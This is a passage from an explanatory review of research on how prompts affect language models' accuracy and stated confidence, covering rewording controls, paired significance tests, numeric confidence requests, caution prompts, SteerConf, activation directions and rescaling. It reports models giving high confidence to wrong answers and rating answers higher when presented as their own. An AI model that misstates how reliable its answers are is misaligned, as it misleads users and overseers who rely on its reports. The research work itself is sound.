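Instructions about format can matter in the same way. When Meincke and colleagues removed the instruction to answer in a set form, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points, but the share it got right on most attempts hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made the model more consistent without making many more of the answers it usually gave correct.

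### How rewording moves confidence

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same questions with ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question." They measured how much confidence varied between wordings that led to the same answer. Stated confidence varied little, with a standard deviation of about one point on a set of science questions and two points on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

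That steadiness is less reassuring because stated confidence also changed little when the answer itself changed. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence a model gave them. Confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, but only by 3 points on the science questions and 7 on PopQA. Stated confidence was also poorly calibrated on PopQA, with an ECE of 0.61.

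The usual scores can fail to detect this. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues assigned each question a difficulty and created a confidence measure that depended on the difficulty but not on the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a measure usefully separates easy questions from hard ones, but the confidence would stay the same if a devil's advocacy prompt changed the answer from Rome to New York.

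Token confidence changed more with the wording, by about 5 or 6 points. Kim and Kang found much larger shifts when they removed most of the original prompt. Xia and colleagues tested mild rewordings that all asked for a short answer, so a persona or a threat might change stated confidence more.

Rewording can also be used to measure a model's confidence. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model's answers to one wording show how sure it is about that wording, which may differ from how sure it is about the question. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question six times and used the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. One condition repeated the same wording, and the other used a different paraphrase each time.

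On 1,000 trivia questions, the paraphrases raised AUROC from 0.790 to 0.849. On a harder set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, AUROC rose from 0.668 to 0.696. Accuracy did not fall. These gains are in discrimination, although Cox and colleagues call them better calibration. Changing the system message or adding irrelevant tokens to the question helped less than paraphrasing.

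They also compared Llama 2 before and after post-training. With twelve answers per trivia question, using six paraphrases instead of one raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the post-trained version, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the version before post-training. This fits the idea that post-training makes a model more sensitive to wording, though Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old. The result matters for testing critique prompts, because a method that asks the same question in several critical ways and checks whether the answers agree may discriminate better only because the wordings vary.

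### The comparisons a fair test needs

Suppose a developer finds that adding "Give the strongest reason why your answer may be wrong, then give your final answer" to a prompt raises accuracy by three points. Several things other than the self-criticism could explain the gain, and each needs its own comparison.

| Comparison | Example | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain control | "Which city lies farther north, Rome or New York?" | The model would have scored as well with no added instruction |
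| Paraphrases of the control | "Of Rome and New York, which is farther north?" | Any rewording moves accuracy this much |
| Filler of equal length | "Here is a question about two large cities. Please read it and then give your final answer." | The gain came from a longer prompt |
| Second attempt without critique | "Answer the question, then work through it again from the start and give your final answer." | The gain came from having another try |
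| Hesitant rewrite of a finished answer | "I could be mistaken, but I believe it is Rome." | A better rating came from a humbler voice |

A single plain control is a weak baseline because its wording may happen to raise or lower accuracy. Several paraphrases show how much accuracy varies with wording alone, and the devil's advocacy prompt has to beat that whole range. Researchers also need to check that the paraphrases preserve the meaning. In Zhao and colleagues' test on school mathematics problems, putting an emotional sentence before the problem changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points, while paraphrasing the problem lowered it by 1.3 to 7.8 points. All four models did worst on the paraphrases written to convey surprise, most likely because some of those rewrites damaged the problems. Rewording only the instruction, as Xia and colleagues did, avoids this.

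A fair test needs filler text as a control because extra text can help or hurt regardless of what it says. Hu and colleagues tested personas on two small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On one model, a persona matched to the task raised the average grade on open-ended tasks from 6.51 to 6.73, but the average over all 12 personas, most of which had nothing to do with the task, was 6.75. Without that comparison, the gain would have looked like a benefit of expertise. Good filler should also resemble the real instruction. For example, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) compared offers of tips from $1 to $1,000 with the line "I won't tip by the way," which mentions a tip without offering one.

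An objection makes the reply longer, which gives the model more room to reason, but filler in the prompt doesn't. The second attempt controls for this, so it should use about as many tokens as the critique. It corresponds to the students in Basel who simply guessed again. If the critique and the second attempt both reach 73%, against a control of 70%, the developer has found a useful prompt, but the improvement can't be attributed to the objection.

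The hesitant rewrite changes only the style of a finished answer, so accuracy stays the same. The person or program doing the rewriting must not know which answers are right, or the hedges could reveal it. If a reader or a program turns the wording into a confidence score, adding "I could be mistaken" to every answer can still improve an overconfident model's ECE without improving its discrimination. An uncertainty prompt has to do better than this rewrite before anyone can say that its hedges reflect what the model knows.

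### Pairs, repeats and the number of prompts

Even with the right controls, a three-point gain can be strong or weak evidence. Suppose accuracy rose from 70% to 73% on 500 questions. If the developer had tested each prompt on a different set of questions, a gap of about that size could easily arise by chance. But both prompts were tested on the same questions, so the developer can ignore the ones where the results agree and count the flips.

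If 20 answers changed from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, the gain is 15 questions out of 500. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. If 60 answers improved and 45 got worse, the gain is still 15 questions, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time. The second prompt is also much riskier to use, because it makes 45 right answers wrong. Readers can't tell these two cases apart when a report gives only the accuracy figures with and without the prompt.

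Repeated runs are necessary because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Lennart Meincke, who worked on both Wharton studies, told Knowledge at Wharton that a model asked the same hard question 25 or 30 times may get it right only a few times. With one run per prompt, some flips are just this variation. But more runs don't make up for too few questions. Dobariya and Kumar found that threats helped Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.3 points, a highly significant result across ten runs. The effect on those 570 questions was therefore probably not random variation between runs, but researchers would have to test other questions to learn whether it holds beyond them.

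The more prompts a developer tries, the more likely one is to look good by luck. A common remedy is the Holm correction, which Dobariya and Kumar applied to their comparisons with the neutral tone. It sorts the results from most to least convincing and tests them in that order. With six comparisons, the first passes if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 0.83% of the time (5% divided by six). The threshold for the second is 1% (5% divided by five), and so on until one fails. Cai and colleagues did not correct their results, arguing that they had planned a small number of comparisons in advance, but they made 54, which is not a small number. In a forecasting test with 38 prompts, about two would pass an uncorrected 5% threshold even if none had any effect.

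The prompt that scores best out of many has usually had some luck, so its advantage tends to shrink on new questions. A statistical correction for testing many prompts doesn't remove this overestimate. The safest procedure is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another.

### Graders and hedged answers

All these comparisons assume that the grader scores an answer's content, not its style. Multiple-choice tests come close to meeting this assumption, but a language model often grades open-ended tasks. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the task was to write an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. The plain reply scored 7 out of 10, while the reply with a writing persona scored 9 and had a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points. Those may be real improvements in an email. But Hu and colleagues say the science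 persona also moved answers toward a structured format that the judge preferred, without adding factual knowledge.

Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first, or the longer one. Hu and colleagues used a model to compare pairs of answers, running each comparison twice with the order swapped and counting a win only if the same answer won both times. This removes most of the advantage of coming first. The longer answer is still longer after the swap, so this can't remove the preference for length, although they say it does. Devil's advocacy makes replies longer almost by definition, so a judge with this preference would reward it even if the objections were worthless.

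Automatic marking can also misjudge hedged answers. Under Kim and Kang's lenient rule, "Rome, although it could be New York" is marked correct whichever city is farther north, because it contains both names. A prompt that makes a model discuss both options would therefore raise measured accuracy even if the model never chose between them. Researchers can avoid this by having the model put its final answer on a separate line and marking only that line.

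When a judge is given the correct answer, as in the studies by Xia and colleagues and Cox and colleagues, its preferences have less influence on the score, but it still has to decide whether "probably Rome" counts as "Rome." Without a reference answer, a judge might penalize a hedge as unhelpful or reward it as careful, and the grading instructions could affect which it does. The scores from Hu and colleagues can't show how judges treat hedging, because the personas in that study changed format, tone and content together.

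A tester can measure the bias directly by giving the judge a plain and a hesitant version of each answer, using both right and wrong answers. A judge that only marks correctness would give both versions the same score. One that marks down every hedge would make a well-calibrated model look worse than an overconfident one, and one that rewards every hedge would favour a model that adds "I could be mistaken" to everything. If the task is to reward honest uncertainty, hedging should lower the scores of right answers and raise the scores of wrong ones.

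## Asking a model for its confidence as a number

The simplest uncertainty prompt tells the model to give an answer and the probability that it is right. This adds a few words to the prompt and works even when a company hides its model's token probabilities. Models usually give a high number, whether or not the answer is right.

### The request, step by step

Here is a full prompt of this kind:

> Answer the question below. Reason first if that helps. Finish with two lines: "Answer:" followed by the name of one city, and "Confidence:" followed by a whole number from 0 to 100, the probability that your answer is correct. Question: Which city lies farther north, Rome or New York?

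A good reply would compare the two latitudes and end with the lines "Answer: Rome" and "Confidence: 95". A program then finds the confidence line, divides the number by 100 and stores it beside the mark for the answer. Several choices in this prompt can change the result.

The wording of the request affects how much the model reasons. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked the model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" and told it to write nothing else. A program can easily read such replies, but the tone tests suggest that banning explanation can lower accuracy.

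The scale can be 0 to 1, 0 to 100, or a list of phrases such as "likely" that the tester converts to numbers. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions for ChatGPT. One used a survey of 123 people about what probability each phrase suggests. The other used the model's accuracy on separate questions where it had chosen that phrase. On science exam questions, ECE was 0.234 when the model gave numbers, 0.166 with the survey and 0.064 with measured accuracy. The drop from 0.166 to 0.064 came from the tester's graded questions, so it doesn't mean the model judged its answers better. A score for how well the confidence values separate correct answers from incorrect ones fell from 0.744 with numbers to 0.674.

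A badly designed confidence scale can make a model's answers much less accurate. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven small models the same trivia questions twice, once asking for a percentage and once listing ten classes from "no chance" to "almost certain". Five of the models scored between 59% and 76% with the percentage prompt, but between 0.2% and 4.2% with the ten-class prompt. Cacioli suspects that the ten-class format, its labels or its ban on reasoning caused the drop. Another likely cause is that the instruction told the models to classify "the answer above" before any answer existed, so they may have replied with a class instead of answering the question.

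A model can give its confidence number before or after its answer. Unless the model has already worked through the question in hidden reasoning, a number given first is a forecast, because there is no finished answer to take into account yet.

A developer can also ask for the number in a separate message. Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT was better calibrated when it gave its answer and confidence in a single reply than when they asked for the confidence in a second message. ECE was 0.068 with one reply and 0.131 with two on trivia, 0.234 and 0.340 on science questions, and 0.389 and 0.431 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for common misconceptions. They compared the two procedures only on ChatGPT.

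Finally, some replies don't give the number in a form the program can read. In Cacioli's tests, this happened with 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones, so discarding these replies lowers measured accuracy.

### Early results

By 2023, researchers had found that models trained only to predict text often have well-calibrated token probabilities, and that post-training can damage this calibration. Tian and colleagues suggest this happens because learning from human ratings encourages a model to put most of its probability on the answer people prefer, instead of giving each answer a probability that matches how often it is right.

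The researchers tested whether stated confidence was any better in five post-trained models. Most of the companies didn't reveal token probabilities, so they estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer.

| Model | Trivia: estimated probability / stated confidence | Science questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
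| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

*All figures are ECE, so lower is better.*

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved Claude models. Tian and colleagues report that asking for confidence often halves ECE. When models gave one answer and one number, ECE halved only on trivia, for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On the science questions, it fell by less than 10% for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Asking for several candidate answers reduced ECE more. Even GPT-4's stated confidence was badly calibrated on TruthfulQA.

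A month later, Xiong and colleagues reported less hopeful results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). They found that models tend to overstate their confidence, possibly because they imitate how people talk about certainty. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) summarizes their result as miscalibration that persisted across the ways they asked for confidence.

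Later comparisons by Kim and Kang and by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) instead found a higher ECE for stated confidence than for token confidence. The 2026 paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six newer open models on MMLU. After post-training, the models' ECE averaged about 0.22 for token confidence and 0.61 for stated percentages. But the method favours token confidence. The token probabilities of the four options can't add up to more than 100%, whereas the researchers asked for a percentage for each option separately, so a model could rate all four as likely.

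### Reasoning models

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) on five question sets with four prompts. The basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The others also asked the model to analyse step by step, to give a confidence at every step, or to give five guesses.

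Averaged over the models, the choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy or calibration, although Claude did worse when asked for five guesses. Mei and colleagues point out that reasoning models already work step by step, so telling them to do so adds little.

The models usually stated more than 85% confidence, even when they were wrong. They were well calibrated on the two easiest sets, where every model got over 90% right, and badly calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which none reached 40%. A model that always stated 90% would show the same pattern. Across the five sets, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four. So good calibration on an easy test is weak evidence that a model is less confident when it is wrong.

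More reasoning improved calibration when it also corrected answers. On graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points, averaged over Claude and o3-mini. But Mei and colleagues also found that extra reasoning raised the models' stated confidence in wrong answers. On questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, average stated confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. ECE rose by the same amounts, because it equals average stated confidence when accuracy is zero.

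Asking a model to review its answer had more effect than rewording the request for confidence. Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning and answer to a fresh session of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right, without inviting a new answer. A neutral request raised average ECE slightly, but telling the model to find flaws in the reasoning lowered it, most of all on SimpleQA. The improvement came from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, while Claude became more confident and worse calibrated. Mei and colleagues did not measure AUROC, so we can't tell whether looking for flaws lowered confidence mainly in wrong answers or in right and wrong answers alike. All four models are also nearly two years old.

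### More confidence in its own answers

In a chat, hidden markers label which text came from the user and which came from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these markers to test whether a model reports higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be the model's own. They took a four-option question, inserted each option in turn as the answer, and asked the model for its confidence in that answer from 0% to 100%. In one condition the answer appeared as the model's reply, and in the other as part of the user's message.

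Stated confidence averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B, and was 11 points in a separate test of GPT-5.2. It also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options, where it averaged between 8 and 17 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a reason to believe it. Models' tendency to agree with their users would have produced the opposite result.

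Asking about each option separately also produced confidence values that added up to more than 100%, although only one of the four options can be right. Across three ways of measuring confidence, the totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose copying the model's answer into a user message and asking for the confidence there. This is easy to do, and it lowered ECE by an average of 0.18 for stated percentages. But the main test differs from ordinary use because the researchers chose the answers, including wrong ones the model might never have picked. Exactly one in four options was right, so average confidence should have been 25%. It was at least 50% when the answers were in the model's own turn, so almost any change that lowered the numbers would have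 improved ECE.

The two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, and they generally saw no clear separation between the confidence values for right and wrong options. The remedy probably moderates an overconfident model's confidence, but it may not help a user find the mistakes.

### Small models that are nearly always sure

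In Cacioli's study of seven small models, the confidence values varied little. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that more than 60% of the values would be 95% or higher, on average across models. The actual average was 91.7%, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Two models never gave a value below 50% in more than 500 replies. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower values carried some information about mistakes.

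Cacioli classifies the stated confidence of all seven models as invalid rather than merely miscalibrated, because rescaling can't separate answers given the same confidence. That is right, but the screening test behind the label is crude because it counts every value of 50% or more as high, which ignores any difference between 60% and 95%. The study also used only one percentage prompt and one set of trivia questions, on models with at most 9 billion parameters.

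The follow-up study found that the stated confidence of one such model, Gemma 3 4B, left out information that other measures captured. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. A simple classifier that Cacioli trained on the model's internal activity reached up to 0.837.

Small reasoning models show the same bunching. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high for wrong answers too. Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution the confidence prior, and they argue that it also makes the problem hard to correct through training.

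Developers can reward a model for honest confidence by subtracting the squared error, as in the Brier score, from its reward. But training can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. For each possible confidence value i, the training pressure on that value is

pressure on value i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model writes the value, uᵢ is the average reward for writing it, and J is the model's current average reward. Suppose 30% would be the right confidence for a hard question, but the model writes it only once in 200 replies. Its advantage then counts for only 1/200 of its full size, and the model keeps writing 95%.

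When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise during training. Afterwards, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower. Still, the trained model's average AUROC across their eight mathematics tests was 0.82, against 0.72 for the original. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.86 by first training the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale, which also cut ECE from 0.145 to 0.086.

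They also trained versions that used different scales. On general questions, a version that rated its confidence as low, medium or high had a better ECE than one that gave percentages (0.241 against 0.328), but a worse AUROC (0.642 against 0.687). The researchers scored "high" as 75%, so that version couldn't express confidence above 75%. With accuracy at around 44%, this limit alone would reduce overconfidence.

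### Two signals inside the model

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) proposes a reason why a model's stated confidence can be inaccurate even when the model has better information internally. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some properties correspond to a direction in that space, and points farther along that direction represent more of the property.

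Miao and Ungar looked for two such directions in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

1. They asked the model to answer questions without mentioning confidence, sampled 50 answers to each, and found the direction that best predicted how often it was right. In Qwen2.5-7B, a question's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy.
2. They asked the model how confident it was that it could answer correctly, without letting it answer, and found the direction that best predicted the number it gave.
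3. They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B it stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

When two directions are at right angles, moving along one doesn't change the position on the other. Miao and Ungar showed that pushing a model's activations along the confidence direction changes what it writes. On mathematics problems, pushing one way raised Mistral 7B's average stated confidence from 65% to 99%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 23%. They then used the likely-correctness signal to choose a different push for each question, which reduced ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

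The low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular. A better test was to remove the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy and then predict stated confidence from what remained. The prediction kept 96% to 99% of its strength. In the reverse test, the prediction of accuracy kept 72% to 96%, so the two signals may overlap a little.

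An instruction can therefore lower the stated number without bringing it closer to the model's real chance of being right. Miao and Ungar used such instructions themselves to get the high and low numbers from which they computed the direction for their pushes. They wrote eleven versions of the confidence request, most with a note about how sure to be.

But prompts may be able to change more than the stated number, and Miao and Ungar didn't rule this out. A prompt that makes the model check a fact could change its answer, its chance of being right and its stated confidence together. Stated confidence can also be useful even though the directions are at right angles. A model may still tend to give higher numbers on questions it gets right, as the AUROC values above 0.5 in Cacioli's study indicate. Miao and Ungar also leave open whether larger models work the same way.

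They also claim that asking for an answer and a confidence together makes calibration worse. When they asked only for confidence, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions (computed by a different method) reached +0.26. When they asked for both, it fell as low as −0.63. They say the reasoning disturbs the confidence signal. But their combined prompt asks for the number before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They also don't compare the calibration of the two prompts. Tian and colleagues made such a comparison with ChatGPT and got better calibration from a single reply in which the answer came first.

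### Does asking for a number change the answer?

There is no good evidence that asking a model for its confidence as a number makes its answers more accurate. Including the request in the original prompt can affect the answer, as any added text can. If the request comes in a second message, the model has already answered, though it might revise that answer in its reply.

Measuring that effect requires two prompts that differ only in the request for a number. None of these studies reports such a test. Tian and colleagues compare calibration, not accuracy. Every prompt Mei and colleagues used asks for confidence, as does every prompt Cacioli gave the seven small models. Miao and Ungar used prompts with and without the request but don't compare the accuracy of the answers. Kim and Kang's result is indirect evidence that a plain request does little, since adding one barely changed how token confidence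 ranked a fixed set of answers.

The clearest effects on accuracy come from other features of the prompt, such as a ban on explanation or the ten-class scale that ruined the answers of five small models. Training a model to state its confidence better is a separate matter because it changes the model itself. In Cacioli's follow-up, an exploratory round of training raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence on trivia from 0.554 to 0.774, but the model's accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

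A developer can get a confidence number without affecting the answer by asking for the number in a second message and keeping the first answer regardless of the reply. With ChatGPT, this method gave worse calibration, so it needs testing on the model in use.

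## Telling a model to be cautious, to hedge or to admit ignorance

Asking a model to rate its confidence as a number doesn't suggest how high the rating should be. Developers who find the ratings too high often go further and tell the model to be cautious, to express doubt in words, or to say "I don't know". Any of these instructions can make an overconfident model sound less certain, but they help readers find mistakes only if the model adds doubt mainly to its wrong answers.

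### Five degrees of caution

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of a prompt asking for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, all now several generations old. The plain version says only that confidence means how likely the answer is to be true. The cautious version adds that the model is making important decisions and "should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence". The very cautious version also tells the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". The confident and very confident versions use parallel wording to push the model toward high confidence.

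| Version | Change in GPT-3.5's average confidence, lowest to highest across seven question sets |
|---|---|
| Very cautious | −26.0 to −14.7 points |
| Cautious | −1.6 to 0.0 points |
| Confident | −1.8 to −0.1 points |
| Very confident | −0.7 to +5.4 points |

The warning about important decisions had almost no effect, and the confident version slightly lowered average confidence on all seven sets. Only the explicit request for low numbers had a large effect. That looks more like following an instruction than reassessing answers, since a model can write lower numbers without checking its answers again.

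The very cautious prompt did improve GPT-3.5's confidence estimates on at least one task, counting objects. With the plain prompt, answers given with 100% confidence were right only about half the time. With the very cautious prompt alone, answers at 100% were right about 90% of the time, and answers at 10% about 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report a 16% fall in ECE and a 29% rise in AUROC, which appear to be percentage points, like the paper's other gains.

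Lowering every confidence score uniformly could not have raised AUROC. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5's AUROC on this task was about 0.50, apparently because nearly all its scores were tied at the top of the scale. The instruction to give lower scores broke the ties, and the model apparently lowered its scores more often on wrong answers. This is the best evidence that a caution prompt can improve discrimination, but it comes from one old model on one task, the paper's opening example.

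### Combining the five replies

The full SteerConf method is a different thing from the very cautious prompt. It asks every question with all five versions and combines the replies:

combined confidence = μ × κ_answers × κ_confidence

Here μ is the average of the five confidence values and κ_answers is the share of replies that give the most common answer. The last factor measures how steady the confidence values are. If σ is their standard deviation, then

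κ_confidence = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Suppose a model answers the question about Rome and New York like this:

| Version | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | New York | 40% |
| Cautious | Rome | 85% |
| Plain | Rome | 90% |
| Confident | Rome | 90% |
| Very confident | Rome | 95% |

The average confidence is 80% and the standard deviation is about 20 points, so κ_confidence is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or about 0.80. Four of the five replies give Rome as the answer, so κ_answers is also 0.80. The combined confidence is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 51%.

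Neither factor can exceed 1, so the formula can only lower the average. If all five replies had said Rome, the combined confidence would still have been only 64%, because the very cautious version had lowered one number as instructed. Part of the method's effect is therefore to lower confidence across the board, which helps an overconfident model whether or not the replies help identify its mistakes. On grade-school mathematics problems, where Llama 3 was already well calibrated and got about 95% right, the method made its ECE slightly worse.

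SteerConf takes its final answer from one of the five replies, depending on where the combined confidence falls between the lowest and highest values. In the example, it picks the reply to the confident version, which says Rome. This rule does not favour the answer that most of the replies gave, but Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant that takes a majority vote.

| Average over seven question sets, with step-by-step reasoning | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
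|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 64.9% | 0.298 | 0.562 |
| GPT-3.5, SteerConf | 61.4% | 0.126 | 0.751 |
| GPT-3.5, SteerConf with majority vote | 66.8% | 0.129 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3, plain prompt | 83.1% | 0.111 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3, SteerConf | 82.3% | 0.073 | 0.770 |
| Llama 3, SteerConf with majority vote | 83.6% | 0.078 | 0.743 |

Zhou and colleagues recommend the original rule when calibration matters most and the vote when accuracy matters most. The vote seems better in nearly every case. It keeps almost all of the ECE improvement and most of the AUROC improvement, and GPT-3.5's accuracy is 5.4 percentage points higher than with the original rule.

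The AUROC gains are large, but five replies contain more information than one, whatever the prompts say. Zhou and colleagues include the natural control, a method that asks the plain question five times. Averaged over five of the question sets, this repetition raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730, and SteerConf raised it to 0.754, so most of the gain came without instructions about caution. For Llama 3, repetition raised AUROC from 0.565 to 0.652, and SteerConf raised it to 0.745. The two methods also combine the replies with different formulas, so even the remaining gap might not come from the prompts. Applying SteerConf's formula to five replies to the plain prompt would have settled this.

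### Better calibration without better discrimination

Two newer studies tested prompt changes other than telling models to be cautious. Both measured calibration and discrimination separately and found that a prompt can improve calibration without improving discrimination.

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models whether one thing directly causes another. For example, exposure to a virus leads to a positive test only through infection, so the right answer for that pair is no. They compared the answers with six published causal diagrams. Every prompt asked for yes or no and a confidence from 0 to 100. One version gave only the names of the two things, and the others added definitions, a request for brief reasoning, five worked examples, or both examples and reasoning.

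No version of the prompt consistently gave the best calibration. Asking Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, for reasoning lowered the ECE of its stated confidence on three of the diagrams but did not consistently raise AUROC. The version with both examples and a request for reasoning produced the largest share of false links stated with at least 80% confidence, so more guidance did not make the models more careful.

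The models in this study tended to state higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, probably because they made many of their mistakes by confidently saying yes. The AUROC of their stated confidence averaged 0.36 for models with up to 14 billion parameters and 0.45 for larger ones, both below the 0.5 expected from chance.

As in SteerConf, agreement among the five versions was a better guide, with an AUROC of 0.66 for the smaller models and 0.77 for the larger ones. Kumar and colleagues warn that the advantage of agreement was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. But this is no evidence against agreement, because their test could not have produced a significant result with only six diagrams. The smallest p-value it can produce is about 0.031, and the correction multiplies that by six, the number of comparisons among the four kinds of confidence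 they studied. The result, 0.1875, is the smallest value they report.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5. A model read up to 16 experimental results and gave the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The hypothesis might be that a certain drug makes a gene more active in a certain kind of cancer cell. Exactly half of the hypotheses were true, but the models' probabilities were generally too low.

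Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, though a 10% probability that a hypothesis is true is also a fairly confident claim that it is false. An instruction to be cautious can therefore be ambiguous. A model told to "give low confidence" here might move towards 50%, which would have helped, or towards zero, which would have made things worse.

The researchers instead told the models to start from a probability of 50% before considering the evidence. This modestly improved calibration but made the models worse at distinguishing correct hypotheses from incorrect ones, possibly because they moved towards 50% on hypotheses they had been judging well. The study doesn't test this explanation. Half the hypotheses were correct, so 50% was the right starting point, but a developer would rarely know this figure in practice.

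The researchers also corrected the probabilities without changing the prompt. Their method, Platt scaling, converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then stretches and shifts it:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

They chose a and b using half of the 2,000 hypotheses in each of three fields of biology, applied them to the other half, and then swapped the halves.

| | Brier score: before → after | Calibration error: before → after | AUROC: before → after |
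|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 → 0.206 | 0.260 → 0.024 | 0.737 → 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 → 0.200 | 0.239 → 0.031 | 0.752 → 0.751 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |

*The calibration error is a version of ECE that does not sort answers into bins.*

Before rescaling, both models had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always says 50%, even though they were much better at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Rescaling removed about nine tenths of the calibration error with almost no loss of discrimination. A developer who has a few hundred questions with known answers should probably try rescaling before any instruction to be cautious. Without such questions, a prompt may be the only option, but the developer has no way to check whether it helped.

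These results fit the earlier finding that a small model's stated confidence comes from a signal nearly separate from the one that tracks its accuracy. However, caution prompts do not always fail, since one worked on object counting.

### Matching words to consistency

Most chatbot users never see a confidence number. They see "It's Rome" or "I think it's Rome", so a model that is unsure needs to show it in its wording. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 16 models do this, using 1,000 questions from each of ten sets.

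They score a reply in three steps:

1. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, splits the reply into separate claims and rates how decisively the reply words each one, from 0 to 1.
2. The model under test answers the same question 20 more times, and Gemini checks how many of these answers support each claim. The share that do is the model's confidence in the claim.
3. The faithfulness of the reply is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers.

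For example, a model might reply, "Rome is farther north, and New York is perhaps at 41 degrees." If the first claim has a decisiveness of 1.0 and 16 of the 20 extra answers support it, the gap is 0.2. If the second claim has a decisiveness of 0.5 and 8 of the 20 support it, the gap is 0.1. The average gap is 0.15, so the reply has a faithfulness of 1 − 0.15, or 0.85.

Faithful wording differs from both accuracy and calibration as defined so far. A model that gives New York in all 20 extra answers gets full marks for stating it without hedging, although it is wrong every time. Faithful wording can therefore warn readers about answers that vary from one attempt to the next, but not about a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating.

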